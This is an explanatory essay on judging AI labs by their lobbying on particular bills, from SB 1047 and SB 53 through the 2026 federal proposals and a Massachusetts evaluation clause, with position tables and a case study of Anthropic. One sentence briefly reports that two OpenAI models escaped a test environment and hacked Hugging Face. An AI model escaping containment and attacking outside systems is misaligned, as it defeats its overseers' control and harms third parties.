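# Judging AI labs by their lobbying on specific bills

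## The test and the bills it is applied to

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several of their leaders have warned that the technology could go catastrophically wrong and have said that governments should regulate it. Since 2024, legislators in California, New York and Washington have written bills to regulate AI, and the labs have had to decide whether to support particular clauses. Some writers on AI safety believe those decisions are better evidence about a lab than anything its chief executive says in public.

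The test compares what a lab says about safety and regulation in general with what it asks of lawmakers when a binding rule is close to passing. Those requests, made directly or through groups the lab funds or belongs to, make up its lobbying record. The lab's general statements deserve some belief if they match this record, but very little if the lab praises regulation every year while trying to defeat or severely weaken each bill that gets near a vote.

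### The fight over SB 1047

This way of judging labs developed in the summer of 2024 around SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's California bill on catastrophic risks from large AI models. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more computing power than any model then known. Kohler and Klaus (2024) write in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that the final version would have required developers to publish and follow a safety plan, take "reasonable care" to avoid enabling mass-casualty events or attacks on infrastructure, and keep the ability to shut a model down. Opponents thought the fears were alarmist and warned that the bill would damage open models and American competitiveness. Supporters answered that it mostly wrote into law promises the labs had already made.

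Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged Congress to regulate AI at a hearing in May 2023, as Fortune (2024) recalled. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licenses for powerful models at that time. In *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, published in The Nation on August 15, 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported that no major lab supported SB 1047 and summarized their stance as "they want regulation, of course, but just not this regulation." Some labs opposed the bill openly, while others asked for a weaker text or let their lobbying groups speak for them.

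A day later, Lovely addressed the industry's most respectable objection, that AI safety is a job for Congress. In *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, a post in his newsletter Obsolete, he pointed out that the Republican House leadership had already promised not to pass such a law, and that eight Democratic members of Congress from California had just asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the state bill. With no federal law coming, companies could say they preferred one without expecting to be bound by it.

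Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, found only one real criticism in OpenAI's four-page letter against SB 1047, which was that the bill was a state bill (*SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, 2024). He asked whether OpenAI would therefore support an identical federal law and call its position "Support if Federal", or admit that "the only concrete objection is not their True Objection". He then noticed that OpenAI was backing a different California bill, AB 3211, on labels for AI-generated content, and concluded that the company had no particular problem with states regulating AI. OpenAI could have replied that its argument was about national-security questions, which it said belong to the federal government, and that deepfake labels hardly raise one. Mowshowitz considered that distinction and found it unconvincing, because AB 3211 would also have bound companies far outside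 California.

Neither man laid down a formal rule in these pieces. Mowshowitz granted that any given regulation can be bad, but objected that OpenAI named no provision it wanted changed and no change that would win its support. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose allied lobbying group co-sponsored the bill, made the bluntest general statement. After Newsom's veto, he wrote that some industry calls for responsible AI were "nothing more than PR aircover," in a statement that Mowshowitz's post on the veto (2024) reprints.

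### Why a bill is more revealing than a speech

Readers can check claims about a bill against its text, which they can't do with a speech in favor of "sensible regulation." When the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that SB 1047 would make developers certify that their models could not cause harm, Lovely could quote the clause saying that "reasonable assurance" did not mean full certainty. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* found that opponents made false claims on several other points, including what the bill meant by perjury and which developers it covered, though it also found real faults in earlier drafts. A company with an honest objection can also point to the line it dislikes and offer a better one.

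A bill also has a deadline. A lab can favor a later, more carefully designed law until the last week of a legislative session, when the choice is this bill or nothing that year. The final yes-or-no decision shows what a person did, but people can still disagree about why. In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but said he wouldn't sign because the bill covered only the largest models. Mowshowitz didn't believe him, since Newsom had been worrying weeks earlier about a chilling effect on the industry. Dean Ball, a policy analyst and critic of the bill, took at least some of the message as sincere.

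The most important part of the test is cost. Economists and biologists use the term *costly signal* for an act that reveals something about an actor because it would be expensive for a different kind of actor. A manufacturer of reliable dishwashers can offer a ten-year guarantee cheaply and a manufacturer of bad ones can't, so the guarantee is evidence of reliability in a way that advertising is not. Praise for regulation is like advertising, because a careless lab can offer it as easily as a careful one. An enforceable duty to test models and publish the results would burden a careless lab more, because it would have to start doing the work or pay penalties, while a careful lab already does most of it. A lab that asks for such a duty has therefore given some evidence that it is careful.

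How much a lab's position on a bill reveals about the lab depends on how demanding the bill is. Supporters of SB 1047 insisted that it was light. Mowshowitz observed that the share prices of Nvidia and the big technology companies hardly moved when the bill was vetoed, or earlier when betting markets turned against it, and inferred that it could not have threatened the industry much. Share prices are a crude measure of this, because one state's rules for future models could matter a good deal to a lab without visibly affecting a day's trading. But if supporters were right that the bill was light, a lab gave up little by backing it, so its support was only weak evidence of sincerity. Opposition would then be stronger evidence against a lab, since a lab that won't accept even a mild rule has little excuse.

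A lab can also profit from a bill it supports. Big firms have long been suspected of welcoming rules that hurt smaller rivals more, a form of regulatory capture, and that suspicion applies to any bill a lab likes. Support is not a costly signal when the bill mainly burdens the lab's competitors. Mowshowitz raised this concern about AB 3211 because OpenAI reportedly had a working watermarking tool that its competitors lacked.

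Taking a position on a bill can provoke a backlash, apart from any effect of the bill itself. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said his support for SB 1047 would "make some people upset," and Mowshowitz took his willingness to upset them as a sign of sincerity. After Anthropic wrote a lukewarm letter in the bill's favor, one prominent opponent called for a boycott.

### From SB 1047 to the federal bills

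After his veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report, and Wiener based a milder bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, written in September 2025 shortly before the legislature passed SB 53, explains how the two bills differ. SB 1047 would have made developers liable for catastrophes, while SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety policies and follow them. In practice, this applies to a handful of companies, most of which already publish such documents, though inconsistently. By the reasoning above, support for SB 53 is weaker evidence about a lab than support for SB 1047 would have been, and opposition is stronger evidence. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed three months after SB 53 became law, takes much the same approach.

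The main dispute in Washington has been over *preemption*, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. A federal *floor* sets a minimum and lets states go further, while a federal *ceiling* forbids them to. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ceiling without any federal minimum, by putting a ten-year halt to state AI regulation in a large budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt that winter, through the annual defense bill, also failed, and President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws instead. The proposed halt was an unusually clear case for the test because it would have required nothing of the labs in exchange.

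The next proposal, the Great American AI Act, did include audits and heavy fines for the biggest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft on June 4, 2026. For three years, it would also have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this could override the California and New York laws and a similar one about to pass in Illinois, but leave alone state rules on how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reported that Trahan's office preferred to say the draft "federalized" these laws rather than overrode them, though the text drew no such distinction. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told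 Roll Call that the draft turned the existing floor "into a federal ceiling."

Trahan defended the draft by saying it would make the best of the state laws a national standard, according to a press release in the archive Capitol Releases. Both descriptions are fair, which is why people who agreed about the risks were divided on the draft. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but worse than nothing as written because of the preemption.

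The sponsors then cut the draft down to its core and introduced it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presented the bill as a uniform national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules. Preemption now covered only the catastrophic-risk questions that the bill addressed, a change that won over the consumer group Public Knowledge, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But preemption no longer had a three-year limit, and Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill would permanently restrict what states could do.

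By December Trahan had revised the bill again, without Obernolte's name on it, and two rivals had appeared. These were Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. None of the three overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." So a lab that says it wants "a federal standard" has not yet said very much, because the phrase could describe either the July ceiling on state laws or any of the three different floors proposed by December.

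| Bill | What it would require | Enforcement | Effect on state law | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Safety plans, reasonable care against catastrophe, shutdown capability, yearly outside audits | State attorney general could seek penalties after catastrophic harm or on imminent danger | None; a state bill | Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024 |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Large developers publish and follow safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Attorney general; fines; whistleblower protection | None; a state law | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
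| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Large developers publish safety protocols and report incidents | Attorney general; fines | None; a state law | Hochul signed it in December 2025 |
| Federal preemption attempts (2025) | Nothing of labs | Outright ban in the House text; loss of broadband money in the Senate's | Ceiling with no federal rule beneath it | Failed in July and again in December |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Public risk frameworks, audits twice a year, incident reports within 15 days | Up to $1 million a day, Roll Call reports | Ceiling on model-development laws for three years | Core became the FRONTIER Act |
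| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Risk frameworks, audits and incident reports, scaled to the developer's size | Developer decides on release; government can halt it | Ceiling on catastrophic-risk rules, with no end date | Went to House committees; later revised |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluations through independent verifiers; no binding federal safety standards | New Commerce Department regulator can block dangerous models | Floor | Pending in December 2026 |
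| MONITOR Act | Federal approval before release of an advanced model | No approval, no release | Floor | Pending in December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside labs, binding safety standards, possible limits on the pace of capability growth | Commerce secretary can block release; developers liable for models' unintended actions | Floor | Discussion draft; most measures would start after 18 months |

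### How a bill moves, and where labs step in

A California bill goes through committees and a full vote in each house, then to the governor. Committees do most of the rewriting and can strengthen or weaken a bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reports that in June 2024 an Assembly committee recommended broader whistleblower protections for SB 1047, shortly after workers at OpenAI and Google had published a letter of complaint. The August amendments weakened the bill by replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care," dropping a proposed new agency and, in most cases, barring the attorney general from seeking penalties before any harm had happened. Michael Cohen, a safety researcher quoted in Lovely's Obsolete post, suspected that this last change mattered less than it appeared to, because most companies' lawyers would frighten them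 into complying anyway.

Labs try to shape these changes by writing to the committee or talking to the bill's author. A company can support a bill, oppose it, or take the position "support if amended," which means it will support the bill only if legislators make the changes it specifies. Much of the pressure goes unreported. Transformer heard that companies were making their complaints about SB 53 mostly in Wiener's office. In the last weeks before the vote, legislators deleted the bill's requirement for independent audits, which would not have started until 2030.

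Once both houses have passed a bill, only the governor is left to persuade. The legislature can override a veto but has not done so since 1979, so SB 1047's opponents concentrated on Newsom. A lab can also ask a governor for more than a signature or a veto. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed a European code of practice or an agreement with a federal agency.

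In Congress the influence can start earlier, because sponsors often circulate a discussion draft for comment before introducing a bill. The FRONTIER Act came out of the June draft in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as astonishingly fast. NetChoice, a trade association, broadly welcomed the June draft but asked for changes to what it called an "aggressive auditing regime." Trade associations lobby for their member companies and often take positions that no member states in its own name. An introduced bill goes to committee, must pass both chambers and needs the president's signature, unless Congress overrides a veto. Any bill still pending when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027 lapses, and its sponsors will have to start again with a new number and quite possibly a new text.

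## How to establish what a lab asked lawmakers for

Bills change so often that readers can easily credit a company with a position it never took, or blame it for one it has dropped. It is safest to start with the text of the bill and the company's own letters before looking at its trade associations, its political spending, the accuracy of its arguments and its later actions. OpenAI is a good company to practise on because its requests have changed. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, asked for a way around California's rules in 2025, and by September 2026 was asking Congress for mandatory rules.

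### Fix the version and the date

A letter is evidence only about the version of the bill that existed when the company wrote it. OpenAI sent its letter on SB 1047 on August 21, 2024, after that month's amendments had weakened the bill, so it was opposing the milder version. But it wrote to Governor Newsom about SB 53 in mid-August 2025, before an Assembly committee amended the bill on August 29 to drop the audit requirement and raise the size threshold for developers from $100 million to $500 million. These changes made several of OpenAI's complaints about burdens obsolete, according to *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critique of the letter that appeared within days. The SB 53 letter is therefore poor evidence of what OpenAI thought of the law Newsom signed.

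The same mistake is easy to make in Congress. On July 15, 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called the Obernolte-Trahan draft "a productive step forward" (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). Eight days later the sponsors replaced that draft with the FRONTIER Act. His praise for the draft doesn't show that he supported the Act or Trahan's later revision.

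### Find the company's own statement

The best source is a formal letter with the lab's position in its heading. OpenAI (2024) marked its letter on SB 1047 "OPPOSE," and OpenAI (2026) marked a letter to Newsom about children's chatbots "SUPPORT." In California, committee analyses also list the organizations that have registered a position. Lobbying disclosures are less helpful because they generally show which bills a company lobbied on but not which side it took.

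Lists that other people have compiled are quicker to use but lose detail. A good one for SB 1047 is Stein-Perlman's *AI companies policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), which draws only on public information. He found that Google had registered as "Oppose Unless Amended" and Meta as having "Concerns." The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* reported that OpenAI, Google and Meta all lobbied against the bill. Both accounts can be right, since a company can register a mild position and still lobby hard. Stein-Perlman's impression was that the companies opposed regulation more in private than in public. That is only an impression, but it is a reason not to treat Meta's "Concerns" as nearly neutral.

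SB 53 is a harder case because sources give three incompatible accounts of OpenAI's position. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), a comparison of companies by a group that campaigns on AI risk, gave OpenAI "no public stance." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company had lobbied against the bill. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, listed SB 53 among the measures OpenAI "has supported."

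"No public stance" is literally defensible. In the published summary of its letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) complained of "a patchwork of state rules" and never mentioned SB 53. But SB 53 was the obvious target, and OpenAI was not indifferent to it. The New Republic reported that the company subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had worked on the bill, for all his documents about it. Lehane's "has supported" is fair for August 2026 but misleading for August 2025, so an accurate record needs a separate entry for each date.

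### Read the changes it asked for

OpenAI argued in its 2025 letter that letting the European code or a federal agreement stand in for California's rules would avoid duplication, and that federal bodies can run national-security tests that a state can't. The second point is partly true, as *The Safe Harbor Trap* concedes. But the critique distinguishes harmonizing two sets of rules, where each government can still enforce its own, from substituting one for the other, which is what OpenAI wanted. The European code is voluntary and largely leaves public disclosure optional, while SB 53 makes disclosure compulsory. The agreements with the federal agency are also voluntary, and its test results need not be public. The exemption would have removed the bill's central duty for any lab that signed the code or a federal agreement, a much bigger request than the word "harmonize" suggests.

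A bill's title can also mislead readers about what a lab supported. In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Act. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the bill would mainly have limited lawsuits against AI developers over catastrophes, provided the developer had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly.

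### Check the trade associations

The Future of Life Institute traced Meta's opposition to New York's RAISE Act through Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that the last of these called for a veto. Google opposed SB 53 through TechNet, which argued that the bill was too broad and that the reports it required could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses.

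Membership in a trade association is weaker evidence than a letter from the company itself. Companies join for many reasons, and the association's position may be a compromise that some members dislike. But a company the size of Google can easily disagree with TechNet in public, and if it doesn't, it benefits from the lobbying without having to defend it. The fairest entry is "opposed through TechNet," recorded separately from anything Google said itself. That entry should count for more if the company sits on the association's board or pays a large share of its budget.

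### Follow the political money

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) needs separate treatment because it invests in AI companies and is not a lab. It lobbied against SB 1047. In 2025 it joined Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, in funding Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates). The New Republic put the super PAC's size at $100 million. Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that by September 2026, super PACs with money from Brockman and a16z were spending heavily to promote a national framework that would override state rules. OpenAI was endorsing state bills that same month.

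The hundred million figure comes from headlines, which often combine what donors have promised, given and spent. Filings with the Federal Election Commission separate these amounts and list the donors, although a nonprofit on that list can conceal its own donors.

Meta's case is simple because Stein-Perlman lists two super PACs that reportedly received tens of millions of dollars each from the company itself, so the spending reflects the company's position. Brockman's donation is harder to attribute to OpenAI, because he gave his own money and the company's other leaders may disagree with him. If every executive's donation counted as the company's, critics could pick whichever executive suited them. But Brockman is OpenAI's president, and a state legislator who faces an advertising campaign he paid for will reasonably assume that OpenAI is displeased. Stein-Perlman also lists Lehane, who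 runs OpenAI's lobbying, as involved in the super PAC Brockman donated to, which makes it harder to treat the super PAC as a purely private project.

Executives' personal actions also need consistent treatment. The Future of Life Institute recorded Elon Musk's personal post endorsing SB 1047 under xAI, and few people objected to treating the two as one. But Musk controls xAI and Brockman doesn't control OpenAI, so Brockman's donation to the super PAC belongs on a separate line. The donation doesn't turn OpenAI's support for a state bill into opposition, but it is a good reason to trust that support less, at least until the company publicly opposes the super PAC's goals.

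### Compare its arguments with the text

The campaign against SB 1047 shows why this step matters. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill covered fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, "regardless of training costs." Brookings found that the bill covered fine-tuning only when it cost more than $10 million. Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. But the bill's perjury clause would not have covered an honest mistake, because perjury in California requires a person to state something they know to be false. These claims led legislators to replace the perjury clause with ordinary civil liability, and Brookings thought that misrepresentation had probably also helped to remove the "reasonable assurance" standard.

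A claim about a bill can be false without being dishonest. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose start-up is backed by a16z, argued that the bill's shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI because developers can't switch off models that other people have downloaded. A June amendment seemed to fix this, but Brookings found its wording contradictory, and legislators clarified it only in the final version. Anyone checking a claim therefore has to compare it with the bill's text at the time the claim was made.

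OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 contained little of this kind to check. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive away talent. Senator Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). The 2025 letter is more open to criticism because OpenAI urged Newsom to spare small developers, whom SB 53 already exempted even before the committee raised the threshold.

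### Record later changes

OpenAI's record changed quickly in the summer of 2026. In July, two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 21 the company asked California to make SB 53 stricter, with compulsory monitoring of models during training and testing and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Then on September 9 Lehane endorsed four more California bills:

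- SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organizations that can assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would create registration and independence rules for AI auditors.
- SB 1119 would require safeguards, parental controls and audits for chatbots that act as companions to children.
- AB 1864 would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders.

Lehane admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these, and said it reconsidered after the recent jump in capabilities. That is a respectable reason, and a company shouldn't lose credit for changing its mind after an accident. But OpenAI may also have had commercial motives. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, as The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) noted, and might have wanted to reassure investors. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI software company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez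 that stricter rules would also protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, but might still be necessary. OpenAI had written in 2025 that large firms can absorb compliance costs and "early-stage teams often cannot."

OpenAI also gave up fairly little by endorsing the bills. All four had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI could affect only whether Newsom signed them. His decision mattered, since he had vetoed SB 1047, but the endorsements came too late to help the bills survive committee. AB 1864 puts its duties on DNA companies, and SB 813, as Lehane describes it, creates assessors but doesn't require any lab to hire one. The August request to strengthen SB 53 is better evidence, because OpenAI said that similar safeguards had already caused it "great cost and delays."

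### Test the federal argument

Since 2024, OpenAI's main stated reason for resisting state bills has been that frontier safety belongs at the federal level. If that was the real reason, the company should have been working hard for a federal law, but in 2025 it mostly wasn't. *The Safe Harbor Trap* objected that OpenAI had neither set out principles for a federal safety law nor put serious lobbying money behind one. The Future of Life Institute recorded the company as supporting federal preemption of state laws when Congress had passed nothing to replace them, so in those years its federal argument was in practice an argument for having no binding rule.

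OpenAI's support for federal regulation became more credible in 2026. The company published a blueprint for it in June, although the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified preemption "far more fully" than the testing methods, risk thresholds and assessors that the system would need. The FRONTIER Act was introduced in July, and Trahan's *What They're Saying* included praise for it from research and advocacy groups but from no AI lab. In September, OpenAI's Lehane asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting before it adjourned. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that OpenAI emailed congressional offices with the same message.

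This was real lobbying for a federal law, and OpenAI deserves credit for it, but Lehane named no bill. He wrote only that the company would "expect to support" legislation that materially raised the safety bar. Two years after Mowshowitz posed his "Support if Federal" question, OpenAI still hadn't committed to any particular federal bill.

### The split over Massachusetts

The labs faced a more demanding proposal in Massachusetts. In July 2026 the state Senate passed an economic development bill with a clause requiring independent evaluators to examine the most advanced models for catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development. Illinois already required a yearly audit, mainly of whether labs follow their own safety rules, while the Massachusetts evaluators would judge for themselves how dangerous a model is.

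The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic praised the bill, while OpenAI and Google objected to it. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart every few months. Fowler warned that they would slow the release of models that defend against cyberattacks.

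OpenAI can fairly say that it was consistent, because Lehane had written in July, before the Senate vote, that states should not conduct highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better. That defence weakened in September, when OpenAI endorsed SB 813 and accepted that California could help build a system of independent technical assessment until Congress acted. After that, OpenAI could hardly object to state involvement as such. Its remaining objection was that a state would require the assessments, and require them so often. The costs and delays may be real, but objecting to them is different from arguing that federal experts would do the reviews better.

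The September statement also shows how easily a summary can go wrong. Lehane wrote that OpenAI supported "independent audits" in the Massachusetts legislation. This was accurate because the proposal also includes a yearly compliance audit, but a hurried reader would conclude that OpenAI supported the whole proposal. In early December, the two chambers were still negotiating the clause. The House version doesn't contain it, and the bill dies if the chambers don't agree by January 5 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

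### Positions by company

In early December, OpenAI, Google and Meta had no known position on the three pending federal proposals: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Two of these had appeared only that week, so the labs' silence means little so far. Anthropic had circulated its own federal bill in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged that bill weaker than the July FRONTIER Act.

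In the table, a dash means that the company has no established position.

| Bill | OpenAI | Google | Meta | a16z (investor) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Opposed, August 21, 2024 | "Oppose unless amended" | Registered "concerns"; lobbied against it | Lobbied against it | "Support if amended," then a lukewarm letter in favor, August 2024 |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Asked for an exemption without naming the bill, August 2025; asked for a stricter law, August 2026 | Opposed through TechNet, 2025 | Called it a step in the right direction after it passed, September 2025 | – | Endorsed, September 2025 |
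| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | None in 2025; listed it as supported, September 2026 | Opposed through an industry group, 2025 | Opposed through three associations, 2025 | Sponsor alleged that it lobbied members of Congress against the bill, 2025 | Policy head voiced concerns, 2025 |
| Federal preemption (2025) | For | Asked for federal leadership and warned against state rules | For | Co-funded Leading the Future | Against |
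| Massachusetts evaluations (2026) | For the yearly audits, against the evaluations, August–September 2026 | Against, 2026 | – | – | For, August 2026 |
| SB 813, AB 1405, SB 1119, AB 1864 (California, 2026) | Endorsed all four by September 9, 2026 | – | – | – | – |
| Federal safety bills (2026) | Qualified praise for the June draft, July 15; asked for mandatory rules without naming a bill, September 9 | – | – | – | Circulated its own draft, October 2026 |

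## A worked case: Anthropic's positions from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic has generally been more supportive of regulation than the other large labs, and it has backed several bills that they resisted. It has also asked legislators to weaken bills. In October 2026 the press obtained a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted, and many of the company's usual allies thought it worse than the one already before Congress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since defended the company's whole record at length. Documents confirm some of what he says, but other parts depend on his account of private conversations.

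### The two letters on SB 1047

On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) sent a letter about SB 1047 to Buffy Wicks, chair of the California Assembly's Appropriations Committee, under the heading "SUPPORT IF AMENDED." Anthropic did not support the bill as it stood, but it agreed with what it called the bill's "safety core," which was that developers of the most powerful models should have a plan for managing catastrophic risks, be honest with the public about it, and have some incentive to make it work.

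Anthropic's main objection was to *pre-harm enforcement*, the state's power to sue a developer for inadequate precautions before any damage occurs. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions were effective. Its leaders had spent months writing its safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Given this uncertainty, a regulator could easily write the wrong standards, and the bill would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, with a mandate that Anthropic considered broad and vague.

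Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Developers would publish a safety plan with whatever contents they chose. The state could act before a catastrophe only if a developer had no plan, didn't carry it out, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a defect in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would be more likely to be liable. This gives companies room to experiment, but it works badly for the worst outcomes, because no company can pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns.

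Anthropic also wanted legislators to:

- drop rules on the pricing of computing power and on checking the identity of cloud customers
- limit whistleblower protection to employees who report false statements or breaches of the safety plan
- remove references to perjury
- give developers 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident

Anthropic promised to support the bill if legislators made all the changes it asked for. If they made only some, it said it "may or may not" support it.

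They made roughly half of the changes. In an August 21 letter from Anthropic (2024) to Governor Newsom, Amodei wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs," but added, "we are not certain of this." He still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and he thought the new rules for auditors were ambiguous. But he expected the burden on companies like his to be manageable.

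OpenAI sent its letter opposing the bill on the same day, largely because it was a state bill. Amodei accepted that catastrophic risks might in theory be a federal matter, but he doubted that Congress would act in time. More than two years later, Congress still hasn't passed a law on these risks.

People who compile lobbying records disagree about how to classify the August letter. Stein-Perlman listed it as neutral, while the blogger Scott Alexander counted it as support. Amodei judged the bill favorably, but the letter's heading gave no position and he never asked Newsom to sign. The letter was about as weak as support can be, but support is probably still the better label, since a governor reading it would learn that a leading developer thought the bill worth having.

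### The charge that Anthropic tried to kill the bill

Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, accuses the company of trying both to weaken SB 1047 and to kill it. Anthropic certainly tried to weaken the bill. Its July letter asked legislators to abolish the new agency and remove most of the state's power to act before harm occurred, and they largely did both. Anthropic argues that strict rules were premature, and its position has been fairly consistent. Amodei told Newsom that prescriptive rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years," and within two years the company was asking for the government to have the power to block models.

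The accusation that Anthropic tried to kill the bill is harder to believe. Legislators accepted many of its demands, and Anthropic then moved toward supporting the bill, although its July letter had left it free to walk away. A long list of demands can be a polite way of opposing a bill if the company expects legislators to refuse, but a company that wanted a veto could have held out for the rest of its demands.

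Amodei gave his own account in a long post on X in early December 2026, answering an advocate of strong AI rules who had accused Anthropic of inconsistency. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) published a full translation of the post as *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). The site did not name the advocate.

According to Amodei, Anthropic decided early on that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one big AI company supported it or stayed neutral. He didn't consider Anthropic a big company at the time. He says he spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, asked other companies about their concerns, sketched several alternative designs and wrote most of the July letter, which Anthropic's state policy lead signed. The company then tried to persuade the rest of the industry to drop its opposition and, he thinks, nearly succeeded. He also called Newsom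 to repeat Anthropic's position. He recalls that one investor made Mafia-style threats to get the company to oppose the bill outright.

The letters fit this account, but they can't confirm the private talks, and Amodei is defending his own conduct. His claim that SB 1047 could never have become law in its original form is plausible, because Newsom vetoed even the weaker version. The veto also counts against his strategy, since the concessions didn't get the bill signed. Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it covered only the largest models, and nothing Anthropic asked for would have changed that.

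Amodei also believes that AI safety advocates unintentionally helped build the anti-regulation coalition of 2025 and 2026 by pushing too strong a bill and making it a tribal cause on social media. This is possible but hard to test. A milder bill might not have prevented the coalition, since OpenAI opposed the bill even after the amendments, and its president later helped fund the coalition's super PAC.

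### State laws and political money

SB 53 closely resembled Anthropic's 2024 proposal but left out the liability for catastrophes. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, before the final vote, while the other large labs were resisting it or keeping quiet.

Anthropic gave up little by backing such a mild bill, but Amodei says the company wanted a tougher one. By his account, Anthropic had written a stronger draft, the bill's author drew on it, and the author then made concessions so that at least one other big company would stay neutral. The late removal of the audit requirement fits this account, but Amodei's word is the only evidence that Anthropic privately argued for a tougher bill.

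Anthropic's opposition to federal preemption in 2025 is better evidence. The proposed halt to state AI laws would have freed the company from them too, and opposing it meant opposing the White House. Amodei attributes some of the government's later hostility toward Anthropic to these fights, although the company also clashed with the Department of War. Anthropic also backed its position with a $20 million donation to Public First Action, announced in February 2026. The group supports candidates who favor AI safeguards and works against Leading the Future. The company itself gave the money, so the donation counts as part of its record.

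Amodei says that SB 53 also allowed Anthropic to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that the company played a key part in passing the Illinois law. The Information's reporting supports his claim about Massachusetts. He doesn't mention New York, where Anthropic's head of policy had voiced concerns about the RAISE Act.

### The June 2026 framework

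In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that publishing safety plans was no longer enough. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed requiring developers to also submit their models to independent evaluation and run a serious security program. It also proposed that the government be able to "block or deter" the release of dangerous models, and that fines rise with a company's worldwide revenue. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and only to companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

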